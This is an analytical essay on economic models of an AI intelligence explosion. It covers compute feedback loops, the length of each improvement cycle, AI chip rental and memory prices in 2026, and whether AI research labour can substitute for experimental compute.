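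Epoch AI's model of AI and the economy, *GATE* (2025), has the same basic cycle and keeps one of Davidson's central parameters, the "FLOP gap". This is the ratio between the effective compute needed to train AI that can do every task and the amount at which automation begins to have a significant effect on the economy. Between these two amounts, the share of tasks that AI can do rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. If the gap is 10,000-fold, for example, each tenfold increase in effective compute automates another quarter of the tasks that AI could not do at the start of the gap.

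The length of takeoff then depends directly on how fast compute grows. If training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year, effective compute grows ninefold a year and closes a 10,000-fold gap in 4.2 years. If efficiency triples every year but training compute stays fixed, closing the gap takes 8.4 years. Both figures exclude the acceleration that research by AI would bring.

Hardware research in *GATE* follows the same type of equation as software research:

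(dH/dt)/H = θ S^λ H^(−φ)

H is hardware efficiency, measured in FLOP per year for each dollar spent on chips, and S is annual spending on hardware research. The exponent λ again allows for duplicated effort, and a positive φ means improvements get harder to find. The model slows this growth as H approaches a physical ceiling. For instance, if the ceiling is a million times today's efficiency, a thousandfold gain is halfway to the ceiling on a logarithmic scale, so growth is half the rate the equation would otherwise give.

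New chips add to the stock while old ones break or become obsolete. With I for the annual value of new chips and depreciation at about 30% a year,

dC/dt = I × H − 0.3C

In this equation, an algorithm that doubles efficiency makes every existing chip twice as useful at once, whereas a doubling of H affects only chips that buyers have yet to install. A fleet that loses 30% of its capacity in a year and adds as much new capacity as it started with ends the year at 1.7 times its original size. If H doubles at the start of the year, the same money buys twice as much new capacity and the fleet ends at 2.7 times its original size, which is 59% more compute rather than 100% more. Eth and Davidson argue for ignoring hardware partly because of this lag.

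*GATE* also drops the assumption of constant cost, though only for fast expansion. Rapid growth runs into shortages in the supply chain, so to add chips worth I a buyer has to spend

C/(χaH) × [(1 + aIH/C)^χ − 1]

The term IH/C is the new compute added per year as a fraction of the existing stock. The parameter a sets how soon crowding begins, and χ sets how steeply costs then rise. The model uses values of χ above 2, so costs rise more than quadratically.

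With illustrative values of a = 1 and χ = 3, adding 10% to the stock in a year makes each chip cost 1.1 times as much as it would under very slow expansion. The multiple rises to 2.3 for adding 100% and 4.3 for adding 200%. Going from 100% to 200% a year therefore multiplies total spending by 3.7 for twice as many chips. Because the extra cost depends on the speed of expansion, a buyer who spreads the same order over several years pays much less. A sudden increase in AI profits would therefore buy far less compute at first than it would at a constant price.

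The model also caps usable compute at 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year, based on how much heat the Earth can shed. That is about 300 million times what 20 million H100s could do running continuously at full speed, so the cap is too high to matter here.

A larger weakness is how investment is set in the model. Davidson had set the growth of spending by hand. In GATE, a benevolent planner chooses it to maximise the value of present and future consumption, with perfect foresight in the baseline version. This planner builds chips well before they pay off, whereas real investors do not know whether they will pay off. Optional extensions add uncertainty or make the planner undervalue research. GATE's results are a better guide to what the technology would permit than to what companies will do.

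### Growth paid for by AI revenue

AI companies can expand their compute without waiting for the whole economy to grow. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips, which help to produce better models. Cunningham and colleagues find that progress accelerates by itself if the combined strength of such loops exceeds 1. They calculate the strength of a loop by multiplying the elasticities along it. If 1% more of one quantity raises the next by 0.5%, and 1% more of that raises the first by 0.8%, the loop has a strength of 0.4.

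Three channels count towards the total:

- **Software:** better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms.
- **Training:** more capable AI earns money for training compute and data, which make the next model more capable.
- **Research compute:** the same money pays for experiments and for running AI researchers, which lead to better algorithms.

An illustrative example shows how much the revenue channels could matter. Suppose the software loop has a strength of 0.6, so progress would fizzle on fixed hardware. Suppose also that a 1% increase in training compute or algorithmic efficiency raises capability by 1%, which in turn raises revenue by 0.3%. The training loop then adds 0.3. If 1% more research compute eventually raises algorithmic efficiency by 0.5%, the research loop adds another 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The total is 1.05, which is above the threshold of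 1, so progress would accelerate and sustain itself.

This result assumes that 1% more revenue buys 1% more new chips. If supply is so tight that 1% more revenue buys only 0.5% more, the revenue loops shrink by half and the total falls to about 0.83. If the industry cannot make any extra chips, more revenue only raises prices, and the revenue loops disappear for the industry as a whole.

The assumption is more reasonable for a single company, however. For example, Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and that its spending on compute was set to double from about $3 billion in that quarter to $6 billion in the next. Part of the new capacity was an entire data centre of about 300,000 H100-equivalents rented from its competitor xAI, which increased Anthropic's compute but not the world's total.

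Cunningham and colleagues note that developers' spending still comes largely from outside investors rather than revenue. Spending can therefore exceed what earnings would support while investors are hopeful, but the loop can break if they lose confidence. Epoch AI expected spending on AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output, and it already took up most of the operating profits of the big cloud companies. If the leading developers run out of other firms' compute to absorb, that spending would have to more than double each year to sustain fourfold annual growth. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

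Cunningham and colleagues do not estimate the revenue loops, which depend on five further elasticities and which they expect to be slower. Their calibration covers only the software loop and multiplies three quantities:

return to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The return to research is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Capability is measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Past increases in scores with training compute suggest that tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points, which makes the last term 6.5. The middle term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, meaning that each additional point has to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

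The observed productivity gain is about 9% per point, or fourfold when compounded over 16 points. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Anthropic's staff have since reported becoming about four times as productive with AI. This gives the loop a strength of about 0.56. A strength of 1 would have required a more than tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

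Cunningham and colleagues think that even the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, because it relies on engineers' self-reports. It also concerns people's tasks, and labour is only one input to research. However, the 9% figure is an average over a period when AI was steadily becoming more useful, so the latest models may well be worth more per point. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding assistants had grown a hundredfold in six months.

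The threshold is at least as uncertain as the observation, because it depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency has been growing, and published estimates of that rate vary widely. The 15% threshold assumes threefold growth a year. It rises to about 18% at 2.5-fold growth, an estimate for the largest training runs. It falls to about 7% at tenfold growth, an estimate for all software improvements together, and the observed 9% would then be enough. The calibration is therefore weak evidence against a self-sustaining acceleration in 2026, and it does not test whether revenue could make up the difference.

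### How long each cycle takes

All these loops take time to go round, and the growth equation ignores this. It treats each improvement as taking effect at once.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave a simple example in 1985, which Ord retells. Computing speed doubles every two years thanks to human researchers. AI then takes over their work and runs on the computers it is improving. After the first doubling the AI researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

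2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. At the end of them computing speed would be infinite, which mathematicians call a singularity.

The arithmetic is right, but it soon implies physically absurd speeds. The tenth doubling would take less than a day and a half, during which the AI researchers would have to invent a chip twice as fast as the last, manufacture it and start running on it.

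Ord's theorem states exactly what such an explosion requires. Let τₙ be the time taken by the nth trip round the loop, which Ord calls the generation time, and let ΔAₙ be the improvement it brings. A singularity occurs if and only if

τ₁ + τ₂ + τ₃ + … is finite, and ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite

A singularity requires infinitely many improvement cycles to fit into a finite time. In Solomonoff's sequence they do, because each cycle takes half as long as the last. If the cycles instead take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length grows without limit and there is no singularity, however large the improvements. When the cycles shorten fast enough, the improvements don't need to grow and can each add the same fixed amount.

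If generation time has a lower limit above zero, only finitely many cycles fit before any given date, and a singularity is impossible. Growth can still be faster than exponential. For instance, if every cycle takes six months and successive cycles multiply efficiency by 2, then 4, then 16, and so on, the time per doubling falls towards zero, but efficiency is finite on every date. For this reason, Ord warns against confusing generation time with doubling time.

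Loops in AI development differ enormously in length.

| Step | Approximate time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Redesigning the software around a model | seconds | Ord |
| Improving the main stage of training | months | Ord |
| Installing delivered chips | weeks to three months | Epoch AI |
| Building a chip factory and starting production | 1.6 to 2.2 years | GATE |
| Replacing today's most advanced chip-printing technology | decades | Ord |

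The time needed to build chip factories limits how short the doublings in Solomonoff's sequence can get. Suppose that construction takes 1.6 of the original two years and research takes the other 0.4, and that faster AI can shorten only the research. The first four doublings then take 2, 1.8, 1.7 and 1.65 years. Two doublings are complete after four years, instead of infinitely many, and ten take almost 17 years.

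That example is too pessimistic in one respect, because not every hardware improvement needs a new factory. AI could design better chips for existing production lines, which would shorten some cycles, and companies can build many factories at once. Both make each cycle more productive. Robots might also speed up construction. But a hardware loop would produce a singularity only if the time for design, production and installation fell towards zero, and nothing about manufacturing physical objects suggests that this is possible.

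On a fixed stock of chips, an algorithm that halves the compute needed to train a given model also halves the training time. If the halvings continued without end, a three-month run would be followed by one of six weeks, then one of three weeks, and the whole infinite series would take six months. Eth and Davidson considered a loop like this, though they did not expect the improvements to continue forever.

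A developer that shortens its runs in this way has to give up something else. Developers normally use better algorithms to train a more capable model in the same time, which increases the gain per cycle but leaves the generation time unchanged. In Dean's schedule for AI 2027, the last two training periods still take about five and four months, even though AI is doing most of the research by then. Some steps are also hard to shorten, such as experiments that have to finish before the next can start. Ord expects the quicker loops, such as redesigning the software around a fixed model, to run out of improvements early if nothing else changes.

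Ord finds it plausible that the generation time will reach a floor while each cycle still multiplies capability by a fixed factor. Growth might then speed up as AI shortens the generation time, become exponential again at a much higher rate once the floor is reached, and finally level off. With a three-month floor, software would improve 16-fold a year if efficiency doubled each cycle and 256-fold if it quadrupled, compared with about threefold today.

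## The cost of one more copy

The assumption of constant cost gives a simple formula for running N copies, each of which needs compute c at a price of p per unit:

total cost = p × c × N

with the same p for every N. The copy in the earlier example costs $0.08 an hour in a fleet of a thousand copies and $0.08 in a fleet of a billion.

The formula combines three separate claims, and a modeller can accept one of them and reject the others:

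- The price of compute does not change over time.
- The price does not rise when people want more copies.
- The average cost of a copy equals the cost of the next one.

The cost of the next copy differs from the average cost when a buyer is large enough to affect market prices. Suppose a developer rents a million chips at $2 an hour each, and renting another 100,000 raises the rent on all of them to $2.10. The total bill rises from $2 million to $2.31 million an hour, so the average chip costs $2.10 an hour, but each additional chip adds $3.10 to the bill. Old contracts can also make the two costs differ, because a developer may be paying $2 on average while the next chip rents at the current market price.

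### Where models assume a constant cost

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates the cost of an AI worker from the price of an H100. It assumes $30,000 for the chip, $30,000 for three years of electricity and 40% utilisation, which gives about 2 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar. It uses an estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain, ten times Greenblatt's figure, or 3 × 10^22 FLOP a year. At that price, an AI worker would cost $15,000 a year.

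In their growth model, output grows by more than 30% a year if

cost per worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. At $15,000 per worker, s has to be at least 20%, which is in line with the historical record of Western countries. If the price doubled, s would have to be 32%. At five times the price it would have to be 62%, and beyond ten times no saving rate would be enough.

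Erdil and Besiroglu call constant hardware prices a conservative assumption, because prices had been halving about every two and a half years. This trend supports their claim about prices over time, but they acknowledge that their calculation overlooks how demand could affect the price of computation. That is a large omission. By their own estimate, all the computing hardware in the world could then run at most about 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the American labour force, so an AI workforce large enough to transform the economy would have needed more chips than existed.

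Dean drops the assumption that the price is constant over time. In the AI 2027 forecast, the total cost of owning one H100-equivalent falls from $50,000 in 2023 to $40,000, $25,000, $20,000 and then $15,000 in 2027, or about 26% a year. It falls even though annual spending on AI data centres rises from $110 billion to $1 trillion over the same period. In the forecast, shortages of packaging and memory limit how many chips suppliers can make but do not raise their price. *GATE* is an exception among these models because it penalises fast expansion.

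In Dean's data, the price of compute also varied by company. In 2024 Google spent about $22,000 on servers per H100-equivalent because it designs its own chips, while Microsoft, which bought almost entirely from Nvidia, spent $39,000.

### What chips have cost to rent

The longest public record of rental prices is for the H100. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives two series in dollars per chip-hour. The composite index combines prices from across the cloud market and gives most weight to the largest providers. The contract series shows the middle half of prices for one-year rentals.

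| Period | Composite index | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | | $2.10–2.70 |

Until late 2025, the record looks much like Dean's forecast. Then contract rental prices for a three-year-old chip, which should have been losing value, rose by about 40% in six months.

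The composite index hardly moved in those months, even though on-demand H100s, which customers rent by the hour without a contract, had sold out by February. SemiAnalysis explains that providers seldom change their on-demand prices, so a shortage first appears as a lack of available chips, and price data can miss it. A modeller who looked only at the index would have concluded that compute was as cheap as ever, when a customer could not have rented any at that price.

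Rents for newer chips rose faster. The investor Tunguz, using an index from the data firm Ornn, reported that the rent on Nvidia's B200 rose from $2.31 an hour in early March 2026 to $4.95 six weeks later, with jumps around the dates of major model releases. By Dean's figures, a B200 is 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so the rent for an H100's worth of compute on a B200 rose from $0.92 an hour to $1.98. Each generation of chips normally makes compute cheaper, but most of that advantage disappeared in a few weeks. By October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, Ornn's data showed rents up 120% since January for the B200, 160% for the H200 and 35% for the H100. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more than at the start of the year.

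Rents fell in November, partly because the supply open to American buyers suddenly grew. The American government tightened its rules on advanced chips in South-east Asia and announced a clampdown on data centres that rent restricted chips to Chinese firms, so Asian data centres that had counted on Chinese customers began to look for American ones. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reports that the hourly rent on a B300 fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. That was a 7% drop, but the rent was still 58% higher than the $4.55 charged a year earlier.

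Other reports suggest a steeper fall. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, a Taiwanese summary of that story, cites an executive who saw multi-year rents for some of the most advanced chips drop by 30 to 40% within weeks, and another who had just signed a contract at up to 20% below October's average. These are individual deals in a market where most contracts are private. IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'* reports that SemiAnalysis found a 10% monthly fall in B300 and GB300 contract rents, which is probably a better guide to the market.

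The same article quotes Elon Musk as saying that large blocks of chips with fast networking were still getting more expensive and that only blocks below about 5,000 chips were getting cheaper. Musk has a stake in these prices, since his company SpaceX both rents chips and rents them out, but SpaceX's own prices are consistent with his claim about smaller blocks. Sen reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* that SpaceX cut its rates for smaller clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the family that includes the B200 and B300, from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. The new rates are still well above the B300 index.

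### Memory prices

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) prices rose later than those of conventional memory. Contract prices for conventional memory chips rose by 93 to 98% in the first quarter of 2026, according to figures in TechRadar's *The AI infrastructure paradox*. HBM makers sell mostly under long contracts, so the large increase comes with the deals for 2027. The Tribune's *Samsung’s HBM prices tipped to more than double in 2027* (2026) puts Samsung's current generation at about $1.50 per gigabit and its asking price for the next, HBM4, in the mid-to-high $4 range. The market researcher TrendForce expected the average HBM price to rise 121% in 2027. Han's *HBM prices set to double in 2027* (2026) had reported in July that memory companies expected a similar increase. Part of the rise in the average price comes from buyers moving to the more expensive HBM4.

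More expensive HBM directly explains little of the rise in chip rents. A GB300 carries about 288 gigabytes of HBM, or 2,300 gigabits, which costs roughly $3,450 at $1.50 per gigabit and would cost $10,350 at $4.50. Spread over four years of continuous use, the extra $6,900 comes to $0.20 an hour, whereas the rent on a B300 rose by more than $3 an hour in a year.

Scarce memory matters more by limiting how many chips manufacturers can finish. Supply is slow to respond, since a new memory factory takes years to build and qualify, and three companies that account for about 90% of the conventional memory market remember the glut of 2023, when SK Hynix lost 7.73 trillion won. SK Hynix has warned that the HBM shortage could last until 2030. Chip designers can stretch the supply by putting less memory on each chip. Park (2026), in *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다*, reports that they are considering stacks of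 eight layers instead of twelve, which would allow more processors from the same output of memory, at 10 to 20% more per gigabyte. (How a shortage of memory raises the cost of a copy is a matter for a later section.)

High prices can temporarily hold back supply. When memory became expensive in early 2026, server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had increased. SemiAnalysis found that some data-centre operators then delayed or abandoned new clusters because they expected lower returns.

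### Will demand outrun supply?

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) tries to measure both the supply of AI compute and the demand for it in tokens. For supply, it estimates how fast the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could produce text if they all ran Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. There were about 3.4 million of these chips at the end of 2025, and they provided roughly 40% of the world's AI compute. The estimate assumes that each user gets at least 35 tokens a second, and it adjusts theoretical speeds to match 111 real test runs.

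The answer depends heavily on how much text the model has to read before it writes 1,000 tokens.

| Tokens read per request | Output tokens per second, all chips |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million |

Capacity at a fixed model size grows about 3.4-fold a year. Epoch AI estimated demand by supposing that every software engineer who uses AI daily, about 47% of 30 million, used it as much as Meta's staff do, or as much as Apple reportedly allows some of its engineers to use it. Meta's staff average about a million output tokens each per day, which gives a demand of about 200 million tokens a second. Apple's limit of $300 a day would buy up to 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6, which raises the estimate to 4 billion a second. As evidence of how fast demand is growing, Epoch AI cites the total number of tokens that Google and other providers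 process, which has been rising about tenfold a year.

If demand grows tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, the ratio of demand to supply grows 2.9-fold a year. For requests of 25,000 tokens, typical of coding agents, demand would exceed supply in four and a half months under the high estimate and in a little over three years under the low one. For requests of 128,000 tokens, the high estimate of demand is already eight times what the chips can deliver.

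The growth rate of demand is the least reliable number here. Supply limits the number of tokens processed, so that number doesn't measure what customers would have bought at a fixed price from a model of fixed size. If the total grew tenfold while capacity for a fixed model grew only 3.4-fold, providers must have met much of the growth with smaller or more efficient models, or by using more of their chips to serve customers. Epoch AI recognises this problem and expects the same to happen in a crunch, with large models becoming more expensive and everyday users moving to small ones that soon match the old frontier models. The supply figure leaves out 60% of the world's compute, but it also assumes that none of the chips it includes are being used for training or experiments.

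Rents rose strongly between Epoch AI's analysis in May and the end of October, as one would expect if demand was outrunning supply. The November fall is weak evidence about the longer trend, because a change in export rules moved chips from one group of buyers to another.

### How far could rents rise?

As long as a copy earns more than it costs, developers want more copies and bid against one another for chips. The bidding stops when the last copy is worth exactly what it costs to run:

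v = p × c

where v is the value of an hour of its labour. Either the price of compute rises to close the gap, or suppliers deliver so many chips that the labour of one more copy is worth less. Which of these happens depends on the elasticity of supply, ε, the percentage by which suppliers increase the amount of compute when its price rises by 1%.

If buyers as a whole spend ten times as much on compute, the price rises by a factor of 10^(1/(1+ε)) and the quantity by a factor of 10^(ε/(1+ε)). One more unit costs buyers as a group (1 + 1/ε) times the price, including the increase in everyone else's rent.

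| Elasticity of supply | Price multiplied by | Compute multiplied by | Cost of an extra unit, relative to the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed supply) | 10 | 1 | none available |
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 3 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 6.3 | 1.25 |
| Unlimited (constant cost) | 1 | 10 | 1 |

With an elasticity of 1, spending 1% more buys only about 0.5% more compute. In the earlier example of growth paid for by revenue, that pushed the combined loops below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

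Nobody has a good estimate of ε for AI chips, and it surely depends on how long suppliers have to respond. New deliveries of compute grew about 2.5-fold a year in 2024 and 2025, when rents were falling, and also in 2026, when rents were rising. This suggests that suppliers respond little to rents within a year. Over five years, with new factories, they could respond a great deal.

The $0.08 copy shows what is at stake. One chip runs 25 such copies and rents for $2 an hour. Suppose that AI improves until the labour of each copy is worth $10 an hour, and that nobody can make more chips. At the old rent, a developer makes $248 an hour in profit on every chip, so rival developers offer more. They can keep doing so until the rent reaches

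25 copies × $10 = $250 an hour

or 125 times the original. A copy now costs $10 to run, and developers who rent their chips make nothing. Their customers gain nothing either, because the number of copies is fixed and competition cannot bring the price of AI labour below $10. The whole surplus goes to whoever owns the chips, and when the owners come to buy more, Nvidia and the memory makers can ask for a share of it.

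The rent of $250 an hour is an upper limit. At that price, renting the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would cost $44 trillion a year, more than a third of world output. Those chips would run 500 million copies, and it is hard to believe that the last of them would still find work worth $10 an hour. If that work were worth $1 an hour, the rent would be $25. At 10% utilisation, each chip would run six copies instead of 25, which lowers the limit to about $60 even if the work is worth $10 an hour.

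Given enough time, high rents attract new supply. If manufacturers could supply any number of chips at a cost equivalent to $2 an hour, they would expand until the rent returned to $2 and the last copy was worth $0.08. AI labour would then be cheap, and its users would get most of the benefit. Constant cost therefore reasonably describes the long run, after supply has caught up. Takeoff models often apply it to periods of months or a few years, but a chip factory takes about two years to start production.

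SemiAnalysis argues that compute rents can rise much further, because users get back five to ten times what they spend on AI tools. But that is an average, and rents stop rising when enough users with low returns drop out. Those users may already be close to that point.

### Contracts and owned data centres

The leading developers do not pay the current market rent for chips. They sign contracts for four or five years, often for 24,000 to 48,000 GB300 chips at a time, or they own their data centres. Changes in the spot price usually don't affect existing contracts, so a developer that secured its chips before rents rose can keep running copies at the old cost.

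The saving from a longer contract can be large. In Benzinga's *IREN Q1 2027 Earnings Call Transcript*, the data-centre company IREN said it had signed a five-year contract at $22 million a year per megawatt and a shorter one at more than $40 million. However, the five-year customer paid about 90% of the cost of the chips in advance, so the lower rate is partly compensation for that prepayment. Long contracts are not always cheaper. In April, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that some firms were paying more than the current on-demand rate to secure future chips.

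This protection lasts only until the contract ends. IREN has rented H100s to a leading AI developer at double their original price, with a gross margin of 86% on its cloud business. Some large contracts also protect buyers less than their size suggests. Anthropic has committed up to $120.5 billion for SpaceX's chips through 2029, but Musk says such agreements are fairly short-term and either side can end them. NOWnews reports that, after an initial period, Anthropic and Google can leave with 90 days' notice. If SpaceX can leave as easily, it could ask for a higher price when rents rise.

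Owning chips protects a developer's budget from rising rents, but each copy of an AI researcher still has an opportunity cost because the developer could rent the chips it runs on to someone else. SpaceX, which makes the Grok chatbot, already rents chips to its competitors. At $250 an hour, other developers would have a strong incentive to do the same. A developer that expects its research to be worth more than the rent can keep using its chips without needing extra cash. Rising rents might therefore make little difference to an intelligence explosion on a fixed fleet of chips.

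Current market rents matter much more to a developer that is still growing, and most to a buyer with no existing contracts, such as a population of agents that pays for its own compute. Suppose a developer has a million chips on old contracts at $2 an hour each, and the market rent is now $4. If it quadruples its fleet in a year, as OpenAI did in 2025, three-quarters of its chips are on the new terms and its average cost is $3.50 an hour. If it quadruples the fleet again at the same rent, the old contracts cover one chip in sixteen and the average reaches $3.88.

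## Can AI labour replace experimental compute?

Better algorithms can give a developer more AI labour from the same chips, but researchers also need chips to test their ideas. They usually test a new training method by training a model with it. If the compute for these experiments stays the same while the number of AI researchers grows a thousandfold, most of them may be left waiting for chips.

Sceptics think limited experimental compute would stop a software intelligence explosion. In their view, AI copies could help a lot at first by designing better experiments and wasting less compute. After that, the number of experiments they could run would limit progress, and each advance would need more experiments than the last because ideas get harder to find. Others think good researchers can learn as much from fewer or smaller experiments, so labour can substitute for compute.

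### A ceiling on research speed

Economists analyse questions like this with a production function, a formula that turns amounts of inputs into an amount of output. Here the output is research, F, and the inputs are research labour, L, and experimental compute, C. (In this section C leaves out the chips that train released models or run copies.) The usual choice is a function with constant elasticity of substitution (CES), in which σ measures how easily either input can replace the other, at any scale. At σ = 0 the inputs work like a recipe, where more flour without more eggs makes no more cake. At σ = 1, each doubling of labour raises output by the same percentage. Above 1, labour could do research with no experiments at all. In symbols,

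F = [aC^ρ + (1−a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1−ρ)

The weight a, between 0 and 1, measures how important compute is. If both inputs start at 1, output starts at 1, and 1% more compute raises it by a × 1%. When σ = 1, the formula becomes F = C^a × L^(1−a), which economists call Cobb–Douglas. Forethought used this version with a = 0.5 when it raised labour to the power of 0.5. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses σ differently, to measure substitution between research tasks in a model without experiments.

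If σ is below 1, then ρ is negative and L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. Only the compute term remains, and output can never exceed

a^(1/ρ) × C

The table shows how research output grows when a = 0.5 and compute stays at 1.

| Labour multiplied by | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 0.91 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 8.3 | 18 | 32 |
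| 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 14 | 109 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 16 | about 1,000 | no limit |

The last three columns are almost the same for a tenfold increase in labour, but their ceilings are 16, about 1,000 and infinity. A small error in σ therefore makes little difference to the result until the increase in labour is much larger, when it can change the result enormously.

The ceiling also depends on a. If a developer spends its research budget efficiently, a is the share it initially spends on compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If research budgets divide the same way, a is about two-thirds, and the ceilings fall from 2, 16 and 1,000 to 1.5, 5 and 58.

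To see what this means for an explosion, we can put F in place of labour in the growth equation:

dA/dt = δ F^λ A^(1−β)

Whitfill and Wu work out when this explodes on fixed hardware, with AI labour growing in proportion to A. In the notation used here, their conditions are:

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | λ > β |
| σ = 1 | (1−a)λ > β |
| σ below 1 | β < 0 |

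The last condition requires ideas to get easier to find as the field advances. Human researchers could then set off an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Progress would stop accelerating well before research output reached its ceiling. With σ = 0.8 and a = 0.5, 1% more labour initially adds 0.5% to research output. After labour has grown a hundredfold, another 1% adds only 0.24%. For progress to keep accelerating, λ/β must be above 2 at the start and above 4.2 by that point. Even the top of the range for language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, 3.21, is below 4.2. On these assumptions, a hundredfold increase in labour would raise research output fivefold, but progress would already be slowing by then.

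### Evidence from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu made the first attempt to estimate σ for AI research. They collected data on OpenAI (2016 to 2024), DeepMind (2014 to 2024), Anthropic (2022 to 2024) and DeepSeek (2023 and 2024), which gave 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

Their method relies on changes in relative prices. When compute gets cheaper relative to salaries, a laboratory that wants to keep its costs down will use more compute per researcher. The size of this shift shows how easily compute replaces labour. With H for the number of staff, w for their average wage and r for the price of compute, minimising costs gives

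ln(C/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

For example, if compute became ten times cheaper relative to wages, a laboratory would roughly triple its compute per researcher at σ = 0.5 and raise it 380-fold at σ = 2.58.

Whitfill and Wu's estimate was 2.58. Taken at face value, it means that labour easily replaces compute and there is no ceiling.

But the calculation treats a FLOP in 2014 as being as useful for research as a FLOP in 2024. Researchers may need to test ideas at close to the size of the best current models, and those models have grown enormously. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run:

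E = x × C/K

K is the laboratory's training compute, and x is how many times smaller than full size an experiment can be and still be informative enough. If a thousandth of full size is enough, x is 1,000. This version gave σ = −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour and compute must be used in fixed proportions.

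The same history can support both results. Suppose, for example, that over some years wages double, the price of a FLOP falls to a fifth, staff numbers grow tenfold, and training and experimental compute both grow a thousandfold. Each near-frontier experiment then needs a thousand times as much compute and costs 200 times as much.

| | Compute | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Amount per researcher | 100 times as much | a tenth as many |
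| Wage relative to the price of one unit | 10 times as high | a hundredth as high |
| Implied σ | 2 | 0.5 |

On the first reading, laboratories bought far more compute as it became cheap, as they would if compute could easily replace staff. On the second, experiments became much more expensive relative to staff, but laboratories cut back on them only a little, as they would if staff were a poor replacement for experiments.

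Whitfill and Wu see one statistical reason to doubt the first version. If raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the estimate of σ, but the estimate changed completely. However, their data make this a weak test. They had no figures for experimental compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Training compute is therefore on both sides of the second equation, which would fit well almost regardless of how research works. The assumption also fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, whose effect the second version is supposed to measure. If the true ratio were constant but not a third, this would do little harm, but if it changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong, and the second badly so.

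The other data have problems too. Staff numbers include people who do no research. Reliable wage data come from company accounts, which cover DeepMind until 2023 and OpenAI only from 2016 to 2018. Whitfill and Wu filled the gaps with data from sources such as job advertisements. They also had to guess which chips each laboratory used each year.

They repeated the estimates with different samples and methods:

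| Sample or method | σ with compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Using local wages to correct for confounding | 2.77 | 0.13 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar, but the 0.89 in the last row is on the other side of the threshold. At a = 0.5, it implies a ceiling of around 300. The margins of error for this estimate and the one for 2020 onwards both include 1, so even the first version does not firmly establish that labour can replace compute.

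Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, later called the findings inconclusive. They propose that laboratories randomise how much labour and compute each research team gets, possibly using AI labour to save money. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Doubling labour is too small a change to settle the question, though. At a = 0.5, it raises research output by 33% if σ is 0.5, by 39% if σ is 0.8 and by 41% if σ is 1. No manager could reliably tell 39% from 41%, yet output is capped at 16 times its initial level if σ is 0.8 and has no cap if σ is 1. A hundredfold increase in labour would make the difference much easier to detect, multiplying output by 5.3 if σ is 0.8 and by 10 if σ is 1. Experiments with AI labour could more plausibly reach that scale.

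### Davidson's case that compute binds late

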